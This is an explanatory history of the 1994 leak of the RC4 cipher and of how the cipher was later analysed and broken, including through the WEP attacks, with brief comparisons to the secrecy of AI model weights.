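# The 1994 RC4 Leak and the Secrecy of AI Model Weights

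## What was RC4, and what about it was secret?

RC4 is a cipher, a method of scrambling messages so that only someone with the right secret can read them. Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, designed it in 1987 for RSA Data Security, a Californian company that licensed encryption software to other software makers. The company treated the workings of RC4 as a trade secret until September 1994, when someone anonymously posted code for it to the Cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for people interested in cryptography and privacy. In August 2014, RC4 was still used for half of all connections under TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, according to *Spritz*, a talk by Rivest and Schuldt (2014) on a proposed successor.

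Writers on security often cite the leak as a warning against "security by obscurity", meaning reliance on a secret design as the main protection. People now raise the same warning in the debate about AI companies that keep the inner workings of their models secret. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), a paper on what the AI field can learn from computer security, describes the idea that hiding a system protects it as a recurring theme of that debate. How far the warning applies to AI models depends first on what RSA was hiding and why.

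### Key and design

RC4 is a symmetric cipher, in which the sender and receiver use the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The key is a short string of bits (zeros and ones) that the users choose and can replace whenever they like. The algorithm, or design, is the fixed series of steps that turns a key and a message into scrambled text. Every user of RC4 has the same algorithm, but each pair of correspondents should have its own key.

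A stolen key lets the thief read the messages encrypted with it, but the users can prevent further damage by picking a new key. A leaked design affects every user at once, and replacing it means new software for all of them. Whether the leak also makes messages readable depends on how strong the design is.

An attacker who has the algorithm can always try every possible key, which is called brute force. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work. A computer can try all of the about 1.1 trillion possible values of a 40-bit key, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, too many for any computer to try. RC4 works with keys of either length, so its protection can be weak or strong depending on the key length its users choose or are allowed to choose.

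### How the cipher works

RC4 is a stream cipher. From the key it generates a keystream, a run of random-looking bytes as long as the message, and it combines the two byte by byte. (A byte is eight bits, or a number from 0 to 255.)

RC4 uses a table with 256 slots, which holds each number from 0 to 255 exactly once, and two pointers to slots in that table. The numbers start in order. The first pointer then moves through the table from beginning to end. At each slot, the second pointer moves forward by the number in that slot plus the next byte of the key, and the contents of the two pointers' slots are swapped. Positions past 255 wrap around to 0, and the key repeats when it runs out. After 256 swaps, the order of the table depends on the key, and the key has no further role. The table has roughly 2¹⁶⁸⁴ possible orders, far more than anyone could search.

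Both pointers now return to the start, and RC4 makes one more swap for each byte of keystream. The first pointer moves forward one slot. The second moves forward by the number now under the first, and the two numbers under the pointers swap places. RC4 adds these two numbers, again wrapping past 255, and the sum gives the position of the slot that holds the next keystream byte. The table therefore keeps changing for as long as RC4 produces keystream. In his blog post *Spritz*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier compared RC4 to a single, slowly self-modifying rotor from an old cipher machine. He called it a "too-good-to-be-true" cipher because something so simple had proved so hard to analyse.

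The last step combines keystream and message by exclusive-or, an operation that compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Here it is for a single letter, with an invented keystream byte:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Message byte (the letter A) | 01000001 |
| Keystream byte | 01101100 |
| Encrypted byte | 00101101 |

The receiver, who has the same key, generates the same keystream byte and applies exclusive-or again. Combining 00101101 with 01101100 gives back 01000001, the letter A. An eavesdropper who sees only 00101101 learns nothing about the letter, because every possible letter has some keystream byte that would have produced this result. This protection lasts only while nobody without the key can predict the keystream or find patterns in it. RC4 also has no separate input to distinguish one message from the next, so the same key always yields the same keystream,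 and engineers who build the cipher into a product have to arrange for fresh keys themselves.

### What Kerckhoffs's principle forbids

The classic rule about secret designs comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which lists six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. Kerckhoffs objected to requiring secrecy for the material part of a system, meaning its tables, code dictionaries and machines, but not for the key.

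Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. An army cannot change its cipher system overnight, and when many officers carry the system, every engagement puts it at risk, even if nobody commits treason. A system that had to stay secret was therefore fit only for commanders-in-chief, but the army wanted one that every column and outpost could carry. Kerckhoffs was less confident about keys than the modern use of his name suggests. He thought the freedom to change them was essential, but also a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through the upheavals of a long campaign.

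Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, later put the rule more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used."

Under both versions, a designer may not depend on the enemy's ignorance of the algorithm. If publishing the algorithm would be enough to let the enemy read the messages, the cipher was already unsound. Neither version requires publication, so a designer can build a cipher that would remain secure if published and still keep it secret. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* also accepts that concealment on top of good protection may well slow attackers down, since they must first work out what they are attacking. It objects to concealment as the main defence, and to its side effects over the years, as fewer people examine a design and report its faults.

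So a secret cipher can satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. The trouble is that people outside the company cannot tell whether it does.

### Why RSA kept the design secret

RSA made its money from licences. For seven years, anyone who wanted the details of RC4 had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, according to the chapter *Other Stream Ciphers and Real Random-Sequence Generators* in Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. A patent would have required RSA to publish the design and would eventually have expired, whereas a trade secret lasts as long as its owner can keep it.

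RC4's design was never a very closely held secret. RSA Data Security's press release *BSAFE 2.0 Announced* (1992) offered RC4 in a programmers' toolkit at $450 for a single user. The toolkit contained object code, which computers run and people can read only with effort, and RSA also sold the human-readable source code. RSA's licensees included Apple, Microsoft, Lotus and IBM. Any customer with the toolkit could, with patience, have worked out the design from the object code. Such an arrangement makes it harder for competitors to copy a product, but it would have been a weak defence against a foreign intelligence service, and the way RSA sold RC4 does not suggest that the company meant it as one.

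Export law was another possible motive. The US government classed encryption software as a weapon and seldom let companies sell it abroad. The Software Publishers Association, a trade body, took the matter to the president's National Security Advisor, who told the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, to work with the industry. This account comes from the NSA's written answers to a Houston newspaper reporter, which *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) reproduces in full. The talks ended in an agreement on 17 July 1992. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reported that the NSA approved two RSA ciphers for export and that companies still had to ask permission to export any other. The two were RC4 and a sister cipher, RC2.

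In return, the industry accepted keys of at most 40 bits. Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption*, a news story on the deal, that a computer running 100 million instructions per second would take a year to break one RC4 message with a 40-bit key. That is about 2,900 instructions per possible key, which is plausible for a cipher that needs 256 swaps before it produces its first byte. Avadis Tevanian of the computer maker NeXT told Garfinkel that a few hundred NeXT workstations could do the job in a day. The government's own standard cipher, DES, had a 56-bit key, which allowed 65,536 times as many possible keys, and the State Department still refused to allow the export of mass-market software with DES.

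The 40-bit key limit was a publicly known weakness. The law imposed it, and a company using RC4 inside the United States could avoid it by choosing a longer key for the same algorithm.

It is harder to establish whether the government also required RSA to keep the algorithm secret. Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist in Auckland, wrote in 1996 that it had, citing RSA. Adam Back (1996), in *Re: A history of Netscape/MSIE problems*, wrote that he had never heard of such a condition and asked where the claim came from. Five days later Gutmann (1996) answered in the same thread with a draft of RSA's FAQ, dated 14 September 1992, in which RSA wrote that it had neither published nor patented the two ciphers "in order to maintain their special export status". Gutmann thought this made sense because publication would have allowed foreign firms to build versions without the 40-bit limit.

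The draft is good evidence of what RSA was telling people two months after the deal, but weaker evidence of what the government had demanded. The NSA gave a different account. In March 1993 Michael Ernst, then at MIT, asked the agency who wanted the secrecy. According to Ernst, the NSA replied that it would be "delighted to see the algorithm published" and that RSA was the one that wanted a trade secret. Ernst added that, given who was involved, "extra disclaimers must apply". Just after the leak, Jim Bidzos, RSA's president, speculated in the *New York Times* that the NSA might now revoke RC4's export status. Jim Gillogly (1994), in *Re: RC4 article in Saturday (Sept 17) New York Times*, reposted Ernst's message and remarked that Bidzos might have no need to worry.

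Gillogly was right about that. When the government published new export rules on 30 December 1996 (Federal Register, 1996), RC4 had been public for more than two years and RC2, which had also leaked, for eleven months. Mass-market software that used either cipher with a key of up to 40 bits still qualified for review in seven working days, compared with fifteen for similar software with other ciphers. The rules described both algorithms as proprietary to RSA and gave the company's telephone number for licensing, but did not require the algorithms to be secret. This does not prove what the parties agreed in 1992, but if secrecy had been essential to the agreement, the government would hardly have renewed the faster review without mentioning the leaks. Michael Paul Johnson had taken his own encryption program through the export process, and in *Re: 40-bit rc2/4* (1997) he called it "amazing"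 that a private company had got itself written into the law in this way.

On balance, RSA kept RC4 secret mainly for commercial reasons. Export status was at most a supporting reason, and RSA either overestimated its importance or found it convenient to mention.

That complicates the charge that RC4 "relied on obscurity". RSA's licensing income did, but whether the privacy of users' messages did depends on how good the algorithm was, and outsiders had little evidence about that before the leak. Steve Bellovin (1993), in *Re: Crack DES in 3.5 hours for only $1,500,000!*, reported that cryptographers who had read RC2 and RC4 under nondisclosure agreements considered them quite strong, provided the key was long enough. His correspondent suspected that the NSA had shaped the ciphers to suit its own codebreaking machines. Bellovin, who worked at AT&T, thought there was no need to suppose the algorithms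 had been weakened, because the NSA could obviously break 40-bit keys or it would never have allowed the exports. Eugene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, was more suspicious. He told Garfinkel that the NSA might already know how to break a proprietary cipher with a government-approved key length.

People inside RSA may also have known more about RC4 than they could disclose. Back recalled that when an outside analyst published a flaw in how RC4 mixes in its key, the cryptographer Paul Kocher replied that he had found the same flaw earlier, while working for RSA. If Back remembered correctly, the secrecy had kept at least one defect from the cipher's users. This does not show that the defect was serious, or that hiding it kept their messages safe.

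### Weights, architecture and safeguards

An AI company's secrets can include a model's architecture and its weights. A model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large calculation. Its architecture is the structure of that calculation, including how many layers it has, how they connect and what arithmetic happens in each. Its weights are the numbers that fill the structure, often many billions of them. Engineers choose the architecture, and a training program then adjusts the weights in small steps, using huge quantities of text and other data, to improve the model's outputs. Two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently because their weights differ.

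Anyone who has the weights, knows the architecture and can pay for the computers can run the model. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta with its Llama series, let the public download the weights. Developers of closed-weight models, such as Anthropic with Claude, keep the weights and sell access through their own services or those of partners. Customers with this "black-box" access can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model itself. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* notes that companies have generally preferred to hide their data collection and training methods as well. Opponents of disclosure cite trade secrets, national security and public safety, and their motives are at least as hard to separate as RSA's.

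Developers also add safeguards against misuse. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the effects of that training are stored in the weights. Input and output filters and monitoring for abuse usually run on the developer's servers, outside the model. RC4 had no such safeguards, since it encrypts whatever its user feeds into it. An AI developer tries to stop some of its own users from misusing the product, so it may have a reason for secrecy that RSA never had.

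## Was RC4 broken within days of the leak?

Most people who have read that RC4 was broken immediately probably got the claim from Wikipedia, directly or indirectly. According to its article on RC4, someone posted the code to the newsgroup sci.crypt, "where it was broken within days by Bob Jenkins". The word "broken" links to a page on distinguishing attacks, which distinguish a cipher's output from true randomness without necessarily revealing any message or key. Writers who repeat the sentence drop the link, so their readers assume that strangers could read RC4 messages by mid-September 1994. Many of the posts from that month survive, and nothing in them would have let anyone read a message protected by a long key.

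### Two anonymous posts

The code first appeared on the Cypherpunks list late on Friday 9 September, under the subject line "Thank you Bob Anderson". The sender used an anonymous remailer, a server that removes the sender's name and address before forwarding a message. Another subscriber posted *Alleged RC4 source code (message header only)* (1994) to alert people whose filters might have discarded such an odd message. The post included the original header and opening lines but left out the code "for obvious reasons". The anonymous sender claimed to have tested the code and found it compatible with the RC4 module in RSA's toolkits. The code's two files together fill about a page.

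On Tuesday 13 September someone signing as "An0nYm0Us UsEr" posted the code to sci.crypt, a public discussion group on cryptography, starting the thread *RC4 ?* (1994). The next day "David Sterndark" (1994) sent a third message, *RC4 Algorithm revealed*, to four newsgroups. He claimed to be "shocked, shocked" that the cypherpunks had harmed America's security, then reprinted the code in full. Several readers took this seriously. Perry Metzger explained in the replies to *RC4 Algorithm revealed* (1994) that Sterndark was a parody of David Sternlight, a contributor who took RSA's side in the argument that followed.

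Matt Blaze (1994) summarised John Markoff's *New York Times* story for the list in *RC4 article in Saturday (Sept 17) New York Times*. The story dated the first posting to Tuesday, which a subscriber signing as bal (1994) pointed out in *NYT/Markoff article on RC4* was four days late. Jenkins published his first result on 15 September, six days after the code reached Cypherpunks and two days after it reached sci.crypt.

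### Was the code genuine?

At first, only RSA and its licensees could say whether the code was really RC4. In *Re: alleged-RC4*, Bill Sommerfeld (1994) called it "Alleged-RC4" because nobody he trusted had vouched for it. Programmers later shortened this to ARC4, which also avoided RSA's trademark. Hal Finney, another subscriber, thought the code contained a typing error. Sommerfeld's reply showed that the suspected error would make no difference on ordinary computers, where a one-byte number automatically wraps to 0 after 255.

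Eric Rescorla settled most of the doubt on the evening of 13 September. He ran five combinations of key and message through both the anonymous program and a legitimately acquired copy of BSAFE 2, an RSA toolkit. The messages ranged from eight bytes to several hundred. The results, which Sterndark reprinted, were identical in every case. Rescorla offered them as "one data point", but the odds of even a single eight-byte match by accident are about one in 18 quintillion. According to the textbook chapter *Other Stream Ciphers and Real Random-Sequence Generators*, other readers with legal copies of RC4 confirmed the match.

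RSA was slower to say so in public. Bellovin wrote that the code "was the real thing", judging from everything he had heard, including comments from RSA's president, Jim Bidzos. John Haugh (1995) quoted Bellovin's message on the security list Bugtraq.

### Reverse engineered or leaked?

Rescorla's test showed that the two programs did the same calculation, but it could not show where the anonymous sender got the code. People argued about that for weeks.

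RSA responded to the leak with a "Warning Notice", which Bidzos asked people to post wherever they had seen RC4. The company complained that someone had "misappropriated and disclosed" its trade secrets in the form of "confidential and proprietary source code". In *cypherpunks mentioned in Z Magazine*, Jonathan Rochkind (1994) copied to the list a magazine article by Mark Chen that quotes more of the notice. RSA called the publication "a gross abuse of the Internet" and promised legal action against anyone it found responsible. One subscriber, Eric (1994), noticed in *RC4* that RSA had come close to saying the posted code was its own but had not said so. He suspected that such a statement would have been untrue.

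The mention of source code suggested that a licensee had leaked RC4, since RSA gave the readable version only to customers who had signed a nondisclosure agreement. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that someone had "apparently violated a nondisclosure pact". Others thought someone had worked backwards from the object code in an ordinary product. On sci.crypt, Eli Brandt guessed that somebody had bought a program that used RC4 and "spent a weekend disassembling it".

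The legal argument was over whether that would have broken any law or agreement. California's trade-secret statute, which another contributor had posted, did not count reverse engineering alone as an improper means of learning a secret. Sternlight replied that RSA claimed to have covered every copy with an agreement forbidding reverse engineering, so the person must have broken a promise. Daniel Bernstein called the claim absurd, because a customer could buy a program containing RC4 in a shop with cash and never agree to anything. Tim Farley added that federal courts had upheld reverse engineering in a dispute between the games companies Accolade and Sega. He also pointed to a case between Microsoft and Stac in which a jury had found no breach of a similar licence clause, although it did find that Stac had misappropriated a trade secret.

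In a message titled *RC4*, John Gilmore (1994) gave a more practical reason to doubt that a disloyal licensee had leaked the code. RSA could compare the posted code with its own. If the variable names, indentation and structure matched, the company would know that its source code had got out and would have every reason to announce it. RSA kept quiet, so the code "probably" did not match. RSA had also sold RC4 as an exportable cipher, so there were copies all over the world, many in countries with more permissive law.

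Other theories about the leak were more far-fetched. Farley wondered whether RSA had released the code itself so that competitors could no longer claim to have rebuilt RC4 without seeing the original, though he added that he was not "the conspiracy-theory type". *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* (1994), an editorial in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, suggested that someone might have found the code by searching RSA's dustbins.

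Nobody has proved any of this, but reverse engineering is the best guess. The anonymous sender compared the code with the object module in RSA's toolkits, as someone working from object code would. By January 2000 Vin McLellan, a long-standing consultant to RSA, was also describing the code as "reverse-engineered" (*Re: legal status of RC4*, McLellan 2000). He did not say how he knew and stressed that he did not speak for the company, but he had no obvious motive for contradicting its earlier story.

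Reverse engineering would also support Mark Henderson's advice to sci.crypt on 14 September to assume that any adversary could do it: "Disassembly is easy. Cryptanalysis is hard."

### What it means to break a cipher

Cryptographers use the word "break" for results that vary widely in seriousness. Plaintext recovery reveals the content of messages. Key recovery reveals the key and therefore every message encrypted with it. A distinguishing attack only determines whether a run of bytes came from the cipher or from a truly random source.

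A loaded die roughly illustrates the difference. If a die lands on six slightly too often, a gambler can prove it by recording enough throws, but still won't know what the next throw will be or what an unrecorded throw was.

Cryptographers still take distinguishing attacks seriously, because a small pattern in the keystream may lead to a larger one. By a strict academic standard, a cipher with a 128-bit key has failed if any attack on it takes less work than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. Jenkins's result easily met that standard. Wikipedia's sentence is defensible in that sense, but it would have misled anyone deciding in 1994 whether to keep using RC4.

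### The bias that Jenkins found

Jenkins tested RC4 as a random number generator. He counted how often the same value appeared twice in a row, and how often it came back after one other value. He reported in *RC4 ?* that immediate repeats were slightly more common than in a random sequence, and repeats after one other value were slightly rarer.

Jenkins measured this on miniature versions of RC4, with tables of 4, 8, 16 and 32 slots instead of 256, because the effect in the full cipher was too small for him to see. He recorded how much output each version had to produce before the bias became clear. With four slots, immediate repeats were about 4% too common. With 32 slots, the excess was under 0.1%, and he examined more than 500 million values to measure it.

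| Slots in the table | Outputs needed to detect the bias |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁷ (128) |
| 8 | 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) |
| 16 | 2²⁴ (about 17 million) |
| 32 | 2²⁸ (about 268 million) |
| 64 | 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) |
| 256 (RC4 itself, first estimate) | 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) |
| 256 (RC4 itself, revised estimate) | 2⁴³ (about 8.8 trillion) |

Jenkins reached the first estimate by extrapolation. The exponent rose by four, from 24 to 28, when the number of slots doubled from 16 to 32, so three more doublings, to RC4's 256 slots, would bring it to 40. The number of outputs needed to detect a bias of one part in n grows roughly as n², so 2⁴⁰ outputs correspond to a bias of one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Jenkins advised against using RC4 in any application that could not tolerate a bias that large.

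About twelve hours later he had a measurement for 64 slots. Detecting the bias had taken 2³³ outputs, twice as many as he had predicted, and he raised his estimate for the full cipher to 2⁴³. The new estimate fits an exponent that rises by five, instead of four, each time the number of slots doubles. By the same rule of thumb, it implies a bias closer to one part in three million.

Each output of the full cipher is one byte, so 2⁴³ outputs are about 8.8 terabytes. A 28,800-bit-per-second modem, which was fast for 1994, would have needed more than 77 years to carry that much data. Jenkins counted 19 instructions for each byte, so a computer running 100 million instructions per second would have generated the data in under three weeks. But an eavesdropper sees the keystream only after it has been combined with the message, so running the test directly would require already knowing 8.8 terabytes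 of messages. Even then, the test would only provide good evidence that the sender was using RC4.

An extrapolation from toy versions could have been wrong, and Finney asked the same day whether Jenkins had a theory to explain the repeats. Jenkins had none at first, but the two of them worked one out over the following week. Finney had found that repeats could not occur when the number under RC4's first pointer was 0. Jenkins then counted how often each number was under that pointer when a repeat occurred in the 16-slot version. Zero turned up about 7,800 times, most other numbers about 61,000 times each, and the highest number almost 119,000 times.

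On 22 September Finney explained the surplus. In the full cipher the highest number is 255, and because positions wrap around, moving a pointer forward by 255 is the same as moving it back by one. If the second pointer is just ahead of the first when this happens, the two pointers change places at the next step and RC4 reads the same slot twice. The shortage at 0 and the surplus at 255 largely offset each other, which is probably why the overall bias is so small. Finney's explanation applies to a table of any size, which gave good reason to think that the full cipher had the bias too, although nobody had yet collected enough output to see it.

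### An attack that would take 2⁹⁰⁰ steps

Jenkins also looked for a more damaging attack. Marcus Leech had suggested that a few hundred bytes of known message might be enough to work out the state of RC4's table, and from there the key. Recovering the state would be a true break, because anyone who has it can predict the rest of the keystream. Jenkins pointed out that seeing a generator's output does not make its internal state easy to deduce.

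On 16 September, Jenkins described one possible attack. The attacker guesses the contents of the table, runs the cipher forward from that guess, and alters the guess whenever its output disagrees with the real keystream. Eventually the guess settles into the true state. This worked on miniature versions of the cipher, though Jenkins admitted that he was "not very clear" on why. The number of outputs needed rose very steeply with the size of the table. By his corrected figures, posted later that day, the 8-slot version took between 2⁸ and 2¹⁶ outputs, and the 16-slot version took more than 2²⁶.

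He imagined that the attack would take "2^900 steps or so" on the full cipher, and he called it "still not practical". It was far slower than trying every possible 128-bit key, which takes 2¹²⁸ steps, fewer by a factor of 2⁷⁷². It was faster only than testing every possible order of the table. Finney suggested a variation that would fill in the table piece by piece and backtrack at each contradiction, but he expected it to be just as impractical on the full cipher.

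### Finney and Johnson on the rest of the design

Finney (1994) made the most prescient observation of the week in *Re: alleged-RC4*, posted on 13 September. He noticed that the 256 swaps RC4 uses to mix in its key closely resemble a well-known faulty method of shuffling cards. The method has 256²⁵⁶ equally likely sequences of swaps, which do not divide evenly among the possible orders of RC4's table, so some orders must come up more often than others.

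Finney's example was the first swap, which puts the first byte of the key into the first slot of the table. The byte stays there unless one of the 255 later swaps happens to pick that slot, and the chance that none of them does is about 37%. In a properly shuffled table, the chance of finding that byte in the first slot would be one in 256, or 0.4%. Finney could see no way to exploit this, because the cipher's output depends on too many other slots at once. Years later, other people found ways to exploit the key setup. In *RSA's comments on RC4 weak keys*, Robert Baldwin (1995), speaking for RSA about another report of weak keys, acknowledged that the company's researchers had known of that problem "for over a year". They had therefore found it at about the time of the leak or earlier.

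Johnson posted the fullest review on the evening of 16 September. He was surprised by how simple RC4 was and by how closely it resembled another company's secret cipher, which he called "brand X". He mainly warned against using a key twice, because someone who knows one message can then work out the keystream and read any other message sent with that key. Johnson called this attack trivial, but it works against every cipher of this type, and using a new key for each message prevents it. He also thought keys longer than about 32 bytes were a waste of effort, and he speculated that the NSA could easily search all the 40-bit keys that export law allowed.

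Apart from these points, Johnson did not "yet see an obvious attack better than brute force", and he thought the designer had carefully balanced the output statistics. Finney formed a similar impression two days later. He had found a state in which the pointers would lock into a repeating pattern, but then realised that RC4 can never reach it from its starting position. He concluded that the designers had probably known about the danger and guarded against it. Sommerfeld also thought RC4 was clearly better than the usual amateur cipher. He reckoned that a machine built for fast key searches would need 256 stages just to set up each RC4 key, compared with 16 stages for DES.

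By the end of that week, the newsgroup had evidence that someone with enough output could tell RC4 from randomness, and it had found a suspicious feature in the key setup. It had not recovered a key or a message. This was weak evidence that the cipher was safe, because only a handful of volunteers had studied it for a few days, and an intelligence agency with years of practice might have seen much more. But if secrecy had been the only thing protecting RC4's users, their protection should have collapsed that week, and it did not. The exception was the 40-bit version, which was already weak before the leak. Now anyone could write a program to search its keys without buying a toolkit from RSA.

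### RSA's response

Some newspapers reported over the weekend of 17 September that the disclosure might endanger the many computer systems that used RC4. RSA denied this. "This doesn't compromise systems that are in use," Bidzos told the *Wall Street Journal*, according to *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat* (King, 1994). King compared RC4 to a padlock, which a thief cannot open just by knowing how it works. Bidzos regarded the leak as a theft of intellectual property and announced that the Customs Service and the FBI were investigating.

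Bidzos had an obvious interest in calming his customers, but his statement matches what Jenkins, Finney and Johnson had found without RSA's help. It also fits the view that RSA had kept the algorithm secret to protect its income.

An analyst told King that the leak might even help the company. Some users had suspected RC4 of containing a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let insiders read messages, and had turned to a rival cipher with a published design. Bidzos said it would now be clear that RC4 had none. The *Dr. Dobb's* editorial said that existing systems "may have benefited, since we can now see that system backdoors don't exist".

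Both went too far. RC4 does leave a designer few places to hide a trapdoor, because its table starts in plain numerical order and contains no unexplained constants. But a cipher's structure can also contain a weakness that only its designer knows to look for, and nobody could have ruled that out by December 1994. Gilmore was more careful at the end of September. He wrote that publication could help or hurt RC4, depending on what public scrutiny revealed, and that RSA could profit by selling its own fast version if the cipher proved strong.

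After the leak, RSA continued to claim RC4 as a trade secret, but McLellan knew of no case in which it had sued anyone for using the algorithm without a licence. By 2000, many commercial products contained unlicensed versions, usually under the name ARC4, and RSA was putting more effort into defending its trademark on "RC4".

RSA chose a different kind of protection for its next cipher, RC5. It had planned to allow free noncommercial use of the code. After the leak, according to the *Dr. Dobb's* editorial, Rivest and RSA were considering a patent instead, and McLellan reports that RSA eventually obtained two. Rivest published the design without waiting for a patent, in the same issue of *Dr. Dobb's* that carried the editorial about the leak.

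## How was RC4 broken in the end?

The first public success against RC4 came in August 1995, through brute force rather than a flaw in the cipher. Hal Finney had posted a recording of a web session protected by SSL, the forerunner of TLS, with the 40-bit key that American export law allowed. Damien Doligez, a computer scientist in France, tried possible keys for eight days on about 120 workstations and two parallel computers until he found the right one.

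The search exposed the contents of only one session, which was an invented order form. Reading another session would have required a new search. Netscape, which made the browser, could already offer Americans 128-bit keys, but the export limit stayed in force. Gutmann later joked that the episode had harmed nothing except Netscape's share price. Back doubted that the price had fallen and thought the publicity might have raised it slightly.

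A month after the search, Andrew Roos, a programmer at Vironix Software Laboratories, pointed out that it had also given more evidence that the leaked code was genuine. A program based on the anonymous post had decrypted a session encrypted with Netscape's licensed copy of the cipher.

### Weak keys

The first real progress against RC4 concerned its key setup, which Finney had noticed in September 1994 resembled a faulty card shuffle. In *A Class of Weak Keys in the RC4 Stream Cipher*, Roos (1995) measured the problem by generating 100,000 random 80-bit keys and using a short formula to predict the table from each key. The formula was right 37% of the time for the first slot, as Finney's reasoning implied, and 0.6% of the time for the 48th, compared with 0.39% by chance.

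For one key in 256, this pattern carries over into the keystream. The first keystream byte then has a 13.8% probability of revealing the key's third byte, again compared with 0.39% by chance.

An attacker could use this by assuming that a key was weak and searching only the weak keys consistent with the first byte. The assumption would be right for only 0.054% of keys, but each search would take 1/65,536 of the usual work. The average work per key found would fall by a factor of 35, as if the key were five bits shorter. This would help only an attacker who had intercepted a great many sessions and needed to read only a few of them.

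About a week later, in *Cryptanalysis of RC4* (1995), Roos described two rarer kinds of weak key that together saved about 11 bits. To have an even chance of finding one 80-bit key, an attacker would need 62 million known messages, each encrypted with a different key, and about 2⁶⁸ trials. At the pace of the August search, the trials alone would have taken more than five million years. The attack was pointless against 40-bit keys, because searching all the keys for a single session was far easier than collecting 62 million messages.

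David Wagner, a cryptographer who had noticed the same pattern independently, replied to Roos on 26 September. He had imagined a simplified version of SSL in which the RC4 key was a public part joined to a secret part. An attacker who could choose the public part would often learn much of the secret part from two or three known bytes of a message. Wagner's moral was "thank god SSL hashes before using RC4", because the real SSL avoided this by first running both parts through MD5, a hash function that gives unrelated outputs for similar inputs.

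Roos similarly recommended discarding the first bytes of the keystream and making sure that successive session keys had no simple arithmetical relation. In his example, a system that made each new key by adding one to the old one could lose about 18 bits of protection.

RSA answered on 29 September, when Baldwin wrote that the weakness did not compromise RSA's products and that RSA had always given its toolkit licensees advice that avoided it. Jeff Weinstein, an engineer at Netscape, called the weakness "probably minor", which was a fair judgement for SSL at the time.

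### The fall of WEP

Two years later, the designers of WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy), the original encryption for Wi-Fi, used almost exactly the design that Wagner had been glad SSL avoided. The devices on a WEP network usually shared one long-term secret key. For each packet of data, the sender chose a 24-bit number, put it in front of the secret key and used the combination as the RC4 key. The sender transmitted the number unencrypted so that the receiver could form the same RC4 key.

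Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir (2001), in *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4*, showed that this arrangement exposed the secret key. With certain public numbers, the first byte of the keystream reveals one byte of the secret key about 5% of the time. The wrong answers are scattered over all the other values, so the right one usually stands out after about 60 packets with such numbers. Wi-Fi packets normally began with the same known byte, so an eavesdropper could work out the first keystream byte.

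Fluhrer and his co-authors estimated that an attacker would need between one and four million packets, depending on how the equipment chose its numbers. Manufacturers had been extending WEP's secret key from 40 bits to 104, but this offered little protection against the attack, which recovers the key one byte at a time. Each additional byte adds only a little work, whereas in a brute-force search it would multiply the work by 256.

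Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir had not tried their attack on a real network. Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin did, with the network administrator's permission and a $100 wireless card. *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP* reports that they had the full key of a working network less than a week after deciding to look at the problem, including the time it took for the card to arrive. The basic attack needed five to six million packets, which they could collect in a few hours on a partly loaded network. Improvements reduced the number to about one million. By 2007, when WEP was still in use, other researchers could recover a 104-bit key half the time from fewer than 40,000 packets, and 95% of the time from 85,000, according to Schneier on Security's *Breaking WEP in Under a Minute* (2007).

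RC4 was partly at fault, because its key setup should not have let related keys produce related keystreams. But WEP had separate faults that would have made any stream cipher insecure. Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and Wagner had already shown that its 24-bit numbers were too short. There are only about 16.8 million of them, so a busy network soon has to repeat one, and with it a keystream. Some wireless cards repeated them even sooner because they started again from zero whenever they were switched on. Johnson had warned against this kind of reuse in his 1994 review of the leaked code.

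The 2001 attack did not work against SSL, which also used RC4. SSL hashed its keys and kept one keystream running from packet to packet, so it did not keep exposing the weak first bytes. Stubblefield and his colleagues concluded that engineers could still use RC4 securely, but they thought a cipher with such caveats was risky for designers without a strong grounding in cryptography. That seems right, and it makes the blame harder to divide between RC4 and WEP's designers. RC4 has no separate input for a message number, so the designers had to combine the number with the key somehow, and they chose the most obvious way.

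RSA had advised against it. Peter Trei (2001), an RSA employee, circulated a note in which Rivest wrote that RC4's key setup was widely known to be "rather lightweight" for this purpose. RSA recommended hashing the key and the number together, or discarding the first 256 bytes of keystream, and either would have defeated the new attack. Trei suspected that WEP's designers had picked RC4, a strange choice for the job, because the 40-bit version was easy to export.

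RSA then helped repair the damage. It worked with the chip company Hifn, and with some help from Rivest, to develop a way of giving every packet its own RC4 key, and the Wi-Fi standards committee accepted the method as an add-on, eWeek reported. WPA, the replacement for WEP that arrived in 2003, still used RC4 so that it could run on existing equipment. Its successor, WPA2, offered the newer cipher AES instead.

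### Biases in every keystream

Hashing protected SSL and TLS from the WEP attack, but it could not remove the patterns in RC4's output. Jenkins had estimated in 1994 that detecting one would take about 2⁴³ bytes of keystream. By 2000, Scott Fluhrer and David McGrew needed only 2³⁰ bytes. In 2001, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir found a much larger bias. The second byte of an RC4 keystream is 0 for about one key in 128, twice as often as it should be, and around 256 keystreams are enough to reveal the bias.

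This is still a distinguishing attack, but it also allows plaintext recovery if someone sends the same message many times under different keys. Combining a message byte with 0 leaves it unchanged, so if an eavesdropper collects enough encrypted copies, the most common value in the second position will be the second byte of the message. Mantin and Shamir pointed out that this endangers messages broadcast to many recipients. They could not recover the key this way, and working out the contents of RC4's table remained hopeless. The best attack known in 2001 would have taken more than 2⁷⁰⁰ steps, fewer than the 2⁹⁰⁰ Jenkins had imagined.

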